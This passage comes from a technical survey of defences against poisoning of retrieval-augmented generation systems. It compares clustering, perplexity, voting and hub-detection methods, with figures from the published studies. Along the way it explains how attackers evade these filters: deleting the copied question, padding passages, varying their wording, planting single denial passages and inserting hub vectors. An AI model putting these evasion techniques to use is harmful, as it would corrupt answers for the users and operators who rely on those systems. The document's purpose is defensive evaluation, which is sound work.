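suspicion = (cosine of the question and the cluster's centre) × log(size + 1) ÷ (average distance from the centre)

A cluster of five passages with a cosine similarity of 0.85 and an average distance of 0.20 scores 0.85 × 1.79 ÷ 0.20, or about 7.6. A looser cluster of three with a cosine similarity of 0.80 and an average distance of 0.30 scores 0.80 × 1.39 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.7. The filter removes the highest-scoring cluster and keeps everything else.

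Jiao and colleagues inserted five poisoned passages per question and averaged the results over six generators, from Llama 2 to GPT-5:

| Attack | Attack success rate (HotpotQA / Natural Questions / MS MARCO) | Poisoned passages removed | Honest passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 4.0% / 0.8% / 8.0% | 100% / 100% / 95% | 3% / 6% / 10% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 6.0% / 5.7% / 16.2% | 99% / 98% / 87% | 1% / 2% / 8% |
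| POISONCRAFT | 2.2% / 4.5% / 2.7% | 99% / 98% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 1% |

An attacker who knows these rules could also use them to evade the filter. Two poisoned passages can never form an eligible cluster by themselves. The filter removes only one cluster per question, so if an attacker planted two separate groups of three, one group would remain. The system would then rely on the extra honest passages from the wider search to outweigh it.

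### Honest passages that look alike

The suspicion score rises when passages are relevant, numerous and consistent, but good evidence has these qualities too. News reports of the same event, which MMR penalises as repetition, could form a tight cluster close to the question. GuardRAG uses the score only to compare clusters and sets no minimum, so if that cluster is the only eligible one, the filter removes it. The cap on the boundary and the minimum size of three limit such mistakes. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that honest agreement can look coordinated, but they report that answers stay useful when there is no attack.

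The last column of the table above doesn't measure this risk directly, because it comes from attacked result lists. The filter can delete only one cluster, and in those lists the poisoned cluster usually has the highest score, so it is deleted and the honest ones stay. On an ordinary question there is no poisoned cluster, so the filter could delete an honest one instead.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, preprint, October 2026) tests ten defences on the same candidate passages from four collections covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law. Under a PoisonedRAG attack, TrustRAG's first stage removed 1.4% of honest passages in the medical collection, about 15% in the general and legal ones, and 66.5% in the financial one. The financial passages come from question sets built on company reports, which repeat the same headings and phrases every year. This repetition probably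 makes honest passages look coordinated.

These figures are rough, since each comes from 40 evaluation questions, with collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents and one small embedding model as the retriever. The general-knowledge test used PoisonedRAG's published passages, but Kumar and Sahaym generated the poisoned passages for the other three collections from templates. Small samples alone still can't explain the gap between 1.4% and 66.5%, and an operator can't assume that a false-positive rate measured on Wikipedia will apply to another collection.

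### Testing each passage separately

RAGuard looks for oddities within each passage without comparing passages to each other, so honest passages aren't penalised for being similar. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, also begin by fetching more passages than the generator needs. They then apply two fluency tests and one similarity test.

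The fluency tests use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. In RAGuard's version, the score is the average of −log(probability) over the words, where each probability is the model's estimate for that word given the words before it. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the score is 3.0. At 1 in 100 it is 4.6. RAGuard splits each passage into two halves and scores them separately. It removes the passage if:

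- the difference between the two halves is unusually large in either direction,
- the worse half has an unusually high score, or
- the whole passage is unusually similar to the question.

"Unusually" means beyond a percentile of the same measure in a sample of texts from the collection. At a setting of 2.5%, the first test removes up to 5% of honest passages because it has two tails, and the other two remove up to 2.5% each, for a total of at most 10%. Kumar and Sahaym's own version removed an average of 9.8% of honest passages across their four collections.

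Nearly all retrieved passages would exceed a similarity limit based on random texts, because the retriever selects passages for being close to the question. Kumar and Sahaym avoid this problem by setting their limits from legitimate passages that had already ranked near the top.

Splitting the passage is meant to expose text that is half fluent prose and half tuned string. Perplexity alone is a weak way to detect attacks written in ordinary prose. Zhou and colleagues found that the perplexity scores of poisoned and clean passages overlapped considerably.

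### Varied passages and single passages

Filters that remove groups of similar passages depend on poisoned passages resembling each other, and attackers can vary them. Zhou and colleagues tested this by prompting for poisoned passages with varied meaning, logic and style. Attack success rates against TrustRAG stayed low, at 1% to 9% on Natural Questions. However, the test used both of TrustRAG's stages, so it does not show whether the clustering still worked or the second stage caught what the clustering missed.

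*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) varies the passages more systematically. Its method plans them as a set, giving each one a document style and a line of support that the earlier ones have not used, while all of them lead to the same false answer. A separate check limits shared wording by capping both the ROUGE-L score of the most similar pair and the average over all pairs. The average alone could hide one pair of near-copies. One passage instead casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer.

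The comparison with PoisonedRAG was well matched. Both attacks used the same language model to write the passages, the same questions and false answers, and the same number of passages, and neither received feedback from the defence. On HotpotQA, with five poisoned passages, five results and no attacker access to the retriever, the average success rate against TrustRAG was 29.00% for the new attack and 2.33% for PoisonedRAG. Chen and colleagues count a success only if the answer contains the false claim and omits the correct one, so their figures are lower than those from looser counts.

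TrustRAG therefore still stopped most of these attacks, but planning the texts differently gave the attacker a twelvefold increase without any knowledge of the filter's settings. The increase could have come from the varied passages, which work against the clustering, or from the doubting passage, which works against the comparison with the model's memory. Across the eight defences they tested, Chen and colleagues found that the attacker gained most against those that cluster passages or look for conflicts between them.

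An attacker who needs only one passage can ignore grouping, as CorruptRAG showed. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) studies another such attack, limited to a single added passage of at most 100 words. The passage names the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason to prefer the false one. Earlier attackers tended not to mention the correct answer, in case doing so led the model to give it.

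TrustRAG's second stage must handle a lone passage almost on its own. It looks for conflicts between the passages and the model's own knowledge, but DenialRAG's passage already includes an explanation of the conflict. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested TrustRAG and four other defences on three question sets and eight generators. All five defences meaningfully reduced the attacks' success rate, but each let some attacks succeed in some settings. The results depended heavily on the generator. DenialRAG was the strongest of the tested attacks on Mistral 7B for all three question sets, while other single-passage attacks did better on some other models.

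### Clues built into the test attacks

Researchers usually test a filter on poisoned passages from an existing attack, and those passages may carry clues that an attacker could easily remove. Kumar and Sahaym found one such clue in PoisonedRAG, whose published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every passage. When they deleted only the question from the published passages, the retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages for their target questions, so an attacker could remove this clue with little loss in retrieval.

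The table gives the results for the general-knowledge collection, with ten candidates per question. The last row is the baseline Kumar and Sahaym included, a simple check for the question's exact words.

| Filter | Miss rate, question included | Miss rate, question deleted | False-positive rate, included / deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% / 15.3% |
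| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% / 11.7% |
| Exact-words check | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% / 2.3% |

A malicious passage that opens with the question is unusually similar to it. Without the question, the passage looks much more like an honest result, and RAGuard's miss rate rises fourfold. When the question is present, the exact-words check beats RAGuard and matches or beats both grouping filters. A high detection rate on passages that contain the question therefore doesn't show that a filter can detect anything more than a copied question.

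The two grouping filters lose much less effectiveness because they detect similarity among the five poisoned passages, which remains after the question is deleted. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed this using both systems' published code. TrustRAG's first stage, given lists of five honest and five poisoned passages, removed 99.6% of the poisoned ones when they included the question and 98.0% when they didn't.

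They also ran the code on the top five results alone, as a deployed system would. With the question included, all five were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG's first stage returned an empty list for 84. This fits the earlier sign that the model answered from memory in such cases. The filter usually had no clean passages to separate from the poisoned ones, and its near-perfect removal rate came mostly from deleting every passage.

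Length can also help identify poisoned passages. In the medical collection, they were typically 42 words long, much shorter than the clean ones. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with three kinds of filler: sentences from clean documents, the same sentences with their words shuffled, and invented words. The shuffled filler is a control because it has the length and vocabulary of clean text but no meaning.

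| Filler | TrustRAG, first stage: miss rate | RAGDefender: miss rate | RAGuard: miss rate | Poisoned passages still retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Honest sentences | 78.1% | 40.5% | 51.9% | 84% |
| Shuffled words | 82.7% | 15.1% | 0.0% | 96% |
| Invented words | 84.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 97% |

TrustRAG's first stage fails with every kind of filler, presumably because the filler makes up most of each passage and so makes the passages differ from one another. RAGDefender appears to do better, but it removed 60% of honest passages when the filler was honest sentences and 36% when it was shuffled words. RAGuard catches every passage with shuffled or invented words because they read badly. Running RAGuard alongside TrustRAG would therefore stop those passages, but when the filler was honest sentences, more than half of the poisoned passages got past each of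 the two.

The medical passages came from templates, so an attacker writing by hand might do better or worse. Even so, an edit this crude, made without any knowledge of the filter, could undo a perfect detection rate, which is a weakness of the grouping approach.

Many published results may depend on such clues. Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning. In eight, they could verify that the test passages contained the target question. Five others used passages with a different giveaway, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times or a length that no honest passage had. Two used passages without the question, and too little was published about the other six to tell. TrustRAG's evaluation is among the eight. Zhou and colleagues say they removed the questions from the passages, but Kumar and Sahaym found no step in the published attack code that does so.

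### Ranking and thresholds

Some filters give each passage a suspicion score and remove those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise such a filter's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

AUROC does not depend on the filter's threshold. Suppose the honest passages score between 0.01 and 0.05, the poisoned ones score between 0.10 and 0.40, and the filter removes everything above 0.50. Every poisoned passage scores higher than every honest one, so the AUROC is 1, but the filter removes nothing, so its miss rate is 100%.

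Kumar and Sahaym saw nearly the same thing with a filter they had trained. It made no errors on the unpadded medical passages. After they padded the passages with invented words, its AUROC was still 0.999, but it missed 97% of the padded passages at its own threshold. A threshold that removed 5% of honest passages would have caught them all. With shuffled words, the AUROC was 0.953, and the filter missed 99% at its own threshold and 32% at the 5% threshold.

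The filter had learned to treat short passages as poisoned. Padding lowered the scores of all the poisoned passages together, which kept most of their order but moved them below the threshold. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained the filter without the length measure, its miss rate on the passages with shuffled words fell from 99% to 3%.

An operator can fix a misplaced threshold only if the scores still separate malicious passages from honest ones, and the fix removes more honest passages. Setting the threshold from the scores of honest passages lowered the miss rate on medical passages padded with honest sentences from 98% to 75%, but removed another 1.5% of honest passages. When Kumar and Sahaym both padded the passages and deleted the question from them, the AUROC fell to 0.503, about chance, so no threshold would have helped. Those changes also weakened the attack, because the retriever returned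 only 18% of the altered passages.

TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender return only a decision to keep or remove each passage. They return no ranking, so good ranking scores can't hide poor decisions. Their miss rates still mean little without false-positive rates, because a filter that removed every passage would miss no malicious ones. Of the 21 evaluations in the review, 12 gave no false-positive rate for the threshold or rule that the filter actually used.

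## Limiting the influence of one passage on the answer

Even a good filter lets some poisoned passages reach the generator, and one may be enough to change the answer. When the generator reads all the passages together, a single passage can change how it treats the others. For example, a CorruptRAG passage presents the correct answer as out of date. Some defences, including RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, therefore limit how much any one passage can change the answer. Both come with mathematical guarantees, which hold only while poisoned passages are a minority.

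### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system in which the generator answers the question from each passage separately and the answers are then combined. With ten passages, one poisoned passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers. It also can't discredit the other passages, because the generator never reads the passages together.

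For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Free text is harder to count, because "Sam Altman" and "Altman runs OpenAI" are the same answer in different words. One of RobustRAG's two solutions counts keywords:

1. The generator answers from each passage, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer adds nothing.
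3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold, min(α · *n*, β), where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer.
4. The generator answers the question again from these keywords alone, without the passages.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, the threshold is 2, so the system drops a word that comes from only one poisoned passage. Two poisoned passages with the same word would meet the threshold. If only five passages produce an answer, the threshold falls to 1, and a single poisoned passage can put its word on the list. An operator can raise the threshold, but this also removes more keywords from unpoisoned passages.

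The other solution combines probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. RobustRAG adds up the probabilities from the separate passages at every step. Suppose nine clean passages each give "Sam" a probability of 0.8 and "Tim" 0.1, for sums of 7.2 and 0.9. A poisoned passage can add at most 1 to "Tim", which brings it to 1.9, still well below "Sam". If the two highest sums are too close, the system uses the token that the model would choose without any retrieval.

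### What the certificate guarantees

RobustRAG's certificate is a proof, for one test question, that the answer will meet a minimum quality if the attacker controls no more than *k*′ of the *k* retrieved passages. This holds whatever the attacker writes in those passages, wherever they rank, and even if the attacker knows every detail of the system.

In a majority vote, the attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the strongest rival answer, so the correct answer is certain to win if its lead among the remaining clean passages is greater than *k*′.

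The table shows two cases of a vote with *k* = 10. In the first, every clean passage gives the answer "Altman". In the second, the four highest-ranked clean passages give that answer, the fifth gives another name, and the rest give no answer. Each poisoned passage replaces the lowest-ranked clean one and adds a vote for the rival.

| Poisoned passages | All clean passages agree: Altman–rival | Only four give the correct answer: Altman–rival |
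|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9–1, guaranteed | 4–2, guaranteed |
| 2 | 8–2, guaranteed | 4–3, guaranteed |
| 3 | 7–3, guaranteed | 4–4, no guarantee |
| 4 | 6–4, guaranteed | 4–5, no guarantee |
| 5 | 5–5, no guarantee | 4–6, no guarantee |

The guarantee ends at five poisoned passages in the first case and at three in the second. The second case is closer to what happens in practice. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) retrieved Google results for three question sets. On average, only 19–31% of the documents for a question contained the correct answer word for word.

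Xiang and colleagues certified 100 questions from each of their question-answering sets against one poisoned passage in ten. The results with Mistral 7B as the generator were:

| Question set | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA (news), multiple choice | majority vote | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, free text | keywords | 71% | 38% |
| RealtimeQA, free text | token probabilities | 62% | 37% |
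| Natural Questions | keywords | 61% | 26% |
| Natural Questions | token probabilities | 62% | 29% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because answers to uncertified questions may also survive an attack. When Xiang and colleagues ran a poisoning attack on the free-text RealtimeQA questions, the keyword method still answered 72% correctly. The attack success rate was 15%, compared with 80% against an undefended system. Calculating the certificate requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so an operator can certify test questions but not live ones.

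With no attack, the undefended system answered 69% of the free-text RealtimeQA questions correctly. The keyword method matched this, while the probability method scored 7 percentage points lower, the largest drop in these short-answer tests. The defence reduced the quality of long answers more, because a list of keywords leaves out most of what the passages contain. In biography writing, the keyword method lowered the quality score from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence.

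Separating the passages also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several of them, and Xiang and colleagues left such questions for later work. Putting passages into small groups recovers some accuracy but weakens the guarantee. For example, if an operator splits ten passages into four groups of at most three, two poisoned passages in different groups can corrupt two of the four answers, and the guarantee no longer holds.

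### Choosing the largest consistent set

ReliabilityRAG also starts with separate answers, but uses them only to decide which passages to keep:

1. The generator answers from each passage separately. The system discards passages that yield no answer.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. At 0.5 or above, the system records a contradiction between the two passages.
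3. The system finds the largest set of passages with no contradictions among them. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The generator answers from the full text of the passages in that set.

Suppose passages 1, 2 and 4 lead to the answer "Altman" and passages 3 and 5 to "Cook". The largest consistent set is 1, 2 and 4, so the system removes the other two. If passages 1 and 4 lead to "Altman" and passages 2 and 3 to "Cook", the sets are equal in size, and the system keeps the pair that includes passage 1. This tie-breaking rule favours the attacker if the poisoned passage ranks first.

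If the contradiction detector makes no mistakes, and the honest passages all agree and form a majority, the largest set contains exactly the honest passages. But honest passages can disagree even without an attack. After a change of chief executive, for example, older articles may outnumber recent ones, and the system would remove the recent ones.

Shen and colleagues also prove a weaker result for an imperfect detector. If at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned and the error rates are low enough, the probability that a poisoned passage gets into the set approaches zero as *k* grows. For short lists, they ran simulations in which the detector wrongly reported a contradiction in 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions. The probability stayed near zero as long as no more than about three in ten passages were poisoned. Both results count only relevant passages and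 assume that the detector's errors are independent, but an attacker whose wording deceives the detector once could probably deceive it repeatedly.

The next table compares the two defences with GPT-4o-mini as the generator and one poisoned passage among ten. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then with the poisoned passage ranked first, then with it ranked last. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for biographies, which are scored out of 100.

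| Defence | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 / 45 / 55 | 66.6 / 58.6 / 63.6 | 81.0 / 75.2 / 72.9 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 / 67 / 68 | 60.4 / 58.0 / 58.8 | 61.2 / 60.9 / 64.8 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 / 70 / 76 | 66.0 / 64.2 / 65.8 | 80.1 / 79.3 / 79.9 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG lost about one point or less, while RobustRAG lost about 6 points on the two question sets and 20 on biographies. RobustRAG's losses were larger than in most of Xiang and colleagues' own tests. ReliabilityRAG does better on long answers because its generator still reads whole passages.

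The contradiction check may contribute less than the design suggests. Shen and colleagues made the detector's verdicts random by reversing each one with a probability of 50%. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA and a malicious instruction in the lowest-ranked of ten passages, accuracy was 51% with random verdicts, 60% with the working detector and 12% with no defence. Much of the protection in this case probably came from passing on fewer passages and preferring high-ranked ones.

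### Using rank as a weight

Searching every possible set of passages is too slow for long lists, so for 50 passages ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random samples of two passages each, generates an answer from each sample, and applies the contradiction check to those answers. High-ranked passages are more likely to be sampled, because each rank has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. The first passage has about 10% of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.06%.

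If the only poisoned passage is at rank 1, 81% of samples are clean on average. With 20 samples, the probability that at least half are clean is at least 97.9%. But if poisoned passages take the top four ranks, they have 35% of the weight and only 43% of samples are clean. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though 46 of the 50 passages are not poisoned.

Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on Natural Questions held up reasonably well with up to 20 of the 50 passages attacked, but they attacked the lowest-ranked passages. The bottom 20 together have less than 4% of the weight. When they attacked a single passage on RealtimeQA, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time at rank 1 and 1% of the time at rank 50.

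The weighting assumes that high ranks are hard for attackers to reach. This is plausible for web search, where companies have spent decades fighting manipulation of their rankings. It is a poor assumption for a retriever that ranks by similarity alone, where poisoned passages often come first. The experiments do not test the assumption, because Shen and colleagues reordered Google's results with a relevance model and chose the attacked positions themselves. An operator can replace rank with a separate reliability score for each source, if one exists that attackers can't easily forge.

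### When poisoned passages hold the majority

Chen and colleagues included both defences when they tested Divide and Doubt, their attack with deliberately varied passages. They inserted five poisoned passages per question and retrieved five results, so the attacker could fill the whole list. The table shows their results for ordinary black-box PoisonedRAG:

| Question set | Generator | No defence | RobustRAG, keywords | ReliabilityRAG |
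|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 59% | 91% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 74% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | Mistral 7B | 89% | 72% | 91% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 38% | 88% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 63% | 92% |
| Natural Questions | Mistral 7B | 91% | 48% | 95% |

These results are consistent with the proofs, because a majority vote with *k* = 5 can tolerate at most two poisoned passages, and here there could be five. Varying the passages made little difference against either defence, since an attacker who already has the majority does not need to disguise it. On HotpotQA, Divide and Doubt succeeded for 61–76% of questions against RobustRAG and 91–93% against ReliabilityRAG.

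ReliabilityRAG never lowered the attack's success rate and sometimes raised it slightly. The differences are small for 100 questions per cell, but the design explains how the defence could do harm. If four poisoned passages agree and one honest passage contradicts them, the largest consistent set is the poisoned one, so the system removes the honest passage. RobustRAG did reduce the attack's success rate, but its answers were not necessarily correct, since a different wrong answer also counts as a failed attack.

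Both defences therefore need an earlier step in the pipeline that keeps the attacker's passages in the minority. Xiang and colleagues recommend reducing the number of poisoned passages at retrieval before applying RobustRAG. A source cap of one passage per source can do this by limiting an attacker with two identities to at most two places in ten, which both columns of the worked vote can tolerate. Grouping filters set no such limit, because their miss rate depends on how the attacker writes. Newer work still assumes that poisoned passages are in the minority. The default test in *PRA-RAG* (2026), another aggregation method with a proof, has one poisoned passage among eight.

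### Whether to retrieve more passages

More unpoisoned passages should increase the correct answer's lead. Xiang and colleagues varied *k*, the number of retrieved passages, from 2 to 20 and found that certified accuracy rose with *k*, though the gains could be smaller above 10. An attacker who has planted several passages can also fill some of the extra places.

Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, tested an attack that benefits from longer lists. It spreads one false claim over five passages, each consisting mostly of harmless text, so that no passage looks suspicious alone. The passages influence the answer by accumulating in the results. Pereira and colleagues ran 108 combinations of question set, retriever, *k*, database arrangement and generator, and used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice. The effects are in percentage points:

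| Change | Correct answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving five passages instead of two | 2.1 or less in either direction | +7.6 |
| Adding a clean copy of the database | +12.4 | −8.4 |
| Poisoning that copy as well | −11.6 | +11.0 |

Retrieving more passages from a poisoned database thus helped the attacker and did little for accuracy. It also lowered the generator's rate of declining to answer by 5.6 points. Adding a clean second database helped considerably, but poisoning that one too cancelled the benefit. None of these tests included a defence in which the generator reads each passage separately. Such a defence might weaken the attack, since the generator would never see the hints together, but any passage that states the false claim outright would still count as a vote for it.

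The largest *k* in this experiment equalled the number of planted passages, so they could fill every place. At higher values, correct passages can outnumber planted ones. Suppose all five planted passages rank at the top and the system takes a majority vote. If every honest passage gave the correct answer, that answer would win from *k* = 11, by six votes to five. If only 30% did, as in the better of the Google results, it would take about 22 passages. An attacker who can add text freely could respond by planting more, unless a source cap fixes how many places they can take as *k* grows.

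## Finding documents that are retrieved for too many questions

The filters and voting methods above work on one result list at a time. They can miss a hub, a document that appears in unusually many lists, because it can look ordinary in any one of them. To find hubs, an operator runs a large set of queries and counts how often the retriever returns each document.

### Counting retrievals

A document's retrieval count is the number of queries in the set for which it reaches the top-k. Every query fills *k* places, so the counts of all documents add up to the number of queries times *k*. This fixes the average:

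average retrieval count = (queries × *k*) ÷ documents

With 10,000 queries, *k* = 20 and 5,000 documents, the average is 40. With the same queries and a million documents, it is 0.2.

The counts can vary widely around that average. *GICDM* (2026) describes two measures of this variation, which are how far the counts for the most-retrieved 1% of points exceed the average, and the share of points that are "antihubs", meaning they are not among the nearest neighbours of any other point. In random test data, both measures rise with the number of dimensions.

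### Why hubs arise naturally

When two vectors are drawn independently from the same distribution, the squared distance between them is, on average, twice the squared distance from either one to the centre of the distribution. If a typical vector lies 1 unit from the centre, two typical vectors lie about 1.41 units apart.

In two dimensions this hardly matters, because when many points share a plane, each has some neighbours much closer than 1.41. In several hundred dimensions, two vectors are rarely close in all of them at once, so most distances are near 1.41. A vector at the centre is then closer to almost every vector than the others are. A document whose embedding lies nearer the centre than most becomes a natural hub.

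Scaling all vectors to the same length, as cosine similarity effectively does, weakens this pattern. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), adding dimensions to random data raised the skewness of the counts from −0.10 to 11.62, but only from 0.05 to 0.37 when the vectors had equal length.

Cosine protects less well when embeddings form clusters, as real ones do. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, measured how often a stored vector is closer to the centre of its collection than to any other stored vector. With 100,000 HotpotQA passages and straight-line distance, this was true of 39–66% of vectors, depending on the embedding model. When they split the collection into clusters of about 100 passages and used each cluster's centre, it was true of more than 84% with straight-line distance and more than 74% with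 cosine. Results for queries were very similar to those for stored passages. Almost no stored vectors lie near these centres, so a vector that an attacker places there has little competition.

### Hubs made on purpose

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, made such a hub for a system that finds images from captions. They averaged the embeddings of 100 captions and altered an image slightly to move its embedding towards that average. They then searched 5,000 images with 25,000 captions and counted how often each image ranked first, which was 5 times on average. The altered image ranked first for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

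This happened because the altered image matched a typical caption better than the correct image did. The altered image had an average cosine similarity of 0.392 with all captions, while a caption and its correct image averaged only 0.311.

This result probably overstates the danger to text collections. Captions and images lie far apart in the embedding space, so correct matches score low and a hub can easily outrank them. When the queries were images too, hubs came first for only 4–20% of them. An attacker can also change pixels by tiny amounts, but can change text only in whole words or parts of words. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, built text hubs by swapping words. These texts came close to the ideal hub vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86, but were not fluent.

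The Black-Hole Attack by Li and colleagues avoids this difficulty by inserting vectors directly. An attacker could do this, for example, through a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings. An operator who computes every embedding from the text prevents this. Li and colleagues added 1,000 malicious vectors to databases of 100,000 vectors, placing them near the centres of 100 clusters. On HotpotQA, with an embedding model called Contriever and exact search by cosine similarity, at least one malicious vector reached the top ten for 99.85% of queries, and malicious vectors filled 93.66% of all top-ten places. The weakest result with exact search came from another model on MS MARCO, where the figures were 77.05% and 57.93%. With Contriever and only 100 added vectors, malicious vectors filled 19–31% of places, depending on the collection.

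Individually, these vectors stand out much less than Zhang and colleagues' image. If 1,000 vectors together fill 93.66% of the ten result places, each appears for 0.94% of queries on average. That is about 95 times the database average, but far below the image's 85%.

### How the Adversarial Hubness Detector works

Cisco, the network-equipment company, offers an open-source scanner for hubs. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe its main steps:

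1. The scanner assembles a set of queries from the embeddings of randomly chosen documents and the centres of document clusters. It adds real user queries if the operator has them.
2. It retrieves the top results for each query and counts appearances, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches.
3. It converts each document's weighted count into a robust z-score, which measures how far the count lies above the typical one.
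4. It groups the queries into clusters by subject and measures how evenly each document's appearances are spread over them.
5. It adds random noise to the queries, searches again, and checks whether the 200 highest-scoring documents still appear as often.
6. It adds up the measures, with a default weight of 1.0 for the z-score, 0.3 for the spread and 0.2 for stability.

If the weight in step 2 were 1 ÷ rank, a document that came first for 30 queries would score 30, and one that came twentieth for 30 queries would score 1.5.

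An ordinary z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but a hub distorts both. The robust version uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the counts from their own median. In its usual form it is

*z* = (count − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

where 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. Suppose seven documents have counts of 30, 35, 38, 40, 43, 46 and 4,000. The median is 40 and the MAD is 5, so the last document has a z-score of 3,960 ÷ 7.4, or about 534. With the mean and standard deviation, its z-score would be only 2.4, because the hub itself pulls the mean up to 605 and the standard deviation up to 1,386.

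The spread in step 4 is the entropy of the document's appearances, divided by its maximum:

spread = −Σ *p* ln *p* ÷ ln(number of clusters)

Here *p* is the share of the document's appearances that fall in each cluster. With ten clusters, a document scores 0 if it appears in only one cluster, 0.30 if its appearances are split evenly between two, and 1 if they are spread evenly over all ten. In Habler and colleagues' tests, hubs aimed at all subjects scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06.

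The evidence for the stability check is harder to interpret. The scanner treats high stability as suspicious because a document near the centre should stay close to a query that moves slightly. Habler and colleagues credit the check with catching a different kind of hub, made by averaging document embeddings, whose appearances changed by up to 68% under noise. But the scanner's rule should give such unstable hubs a lower score. The test also used 15 times the default noise, which would reduce the cosine similarity between a 512-dimensional, unit-length query and its noisy version to about 0.28.

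### When most documents have no hits

The robust z-score works when most documents are retrieved at least once. In the main tests, Habler and colleagues used 10,000 queries, *k* = 20 and about 5,000 documents, so each document was retrieved about 40 times on average. They later ran the same configuration on a million web passages from MS MARCO. The queries returned 200,000 results, so at least 800,000 passages had a count of zero. The median count was therefore 0, and because most counts equalled the median, the MAD was also 0 and the formula would divide by zero.

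Habler and colleagues report finite scores for this collection, so the software must handle the case somehow, but they do not explain how. The method affects what the score means. In a similar formula for single topics, Pathak and Sharma never let the divisor fall below the rate that one appearance represents. When the median is 0 and the divisor is at this floor, the z-score equals the number of appearances. A score of 5 then means five appearances, which is much less remarkable than five standard deviations.

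Li and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring documents with no appearances. Their filter takes the median of the remaining counts and removes every vector whose count is more than twice the median. If the median is 1, the filter removes a vector with three appearances.

Running more queries would also help, but restoring an average of 40 retrievals per document would take two million queries for a million documents at *k* = 20.

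### Detection rates and the number of alerts

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two image collections and five in a collection of financial texts. Each collection had about 5,000 items. They measured recall, the share of planted hubs found, when an operator inspects only a fixed share of the items, called the alert budget. On both image collections, a budget of 0.2% gave ten alerts, nine of which were hubs, so recall was 90%. A budget of 0.4% gave 20 alerts, which included all ten hubs. On the financial texts, five alerts were enough to find all five hubs.

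On one of the image collections, the z-score alone found 80% of the hubs at the 0.2% budget. Adding the spread measure raised this to 100%, while the full scanner found 90%. There were ten hubs, so these results differ by one or two documents.

The precision of these results depends on how common the hubs were. They made up 0.2% of the image collections, exactly the size of the budget. The table keeps ten hubs, the 0.2% budget and 90% recall, and changes only the size of the collection:

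| Documents | Alerts | Hubs found | Share of alerts that are hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 9 | 0.45% |

In a collection of a million documents, the operator would inspect 2,000 to find nine hubs, or about 222 per hub. At two minutes per document, that would take about 67 hours. The scanner's default labels produce even more alerts because they mark the top 1% of documents as high risk, which is 10,000 in a million, even if nobody has attacked the collection.

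A fixed cut-off could shorten the list if hubs score far above everything else. In the MS MARCO scan, 99.9% of passages scored 5.0 or less and none of the top 2,000 reached 10. Hubs in the small collections had scored 13–17, so Habler and colleagues suggest investigating only documents that score above 10. However, they didn't plant any hubs among the million MS MARCO passages. The average count was also 0.2 there, compared with 40 in the small collections, so scores from the two settings may not be comparable. An operator could test the cut-off by adding a few harmless hubs to the real collection and checking where they rank.

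### Hubs limited to one subject

An attacker may want a document to appear for every question about one subject, such as loans, and only for those. Its total count would then be lower than that of a document aimed at all questions, and its appearances would not be spread over many subjects.

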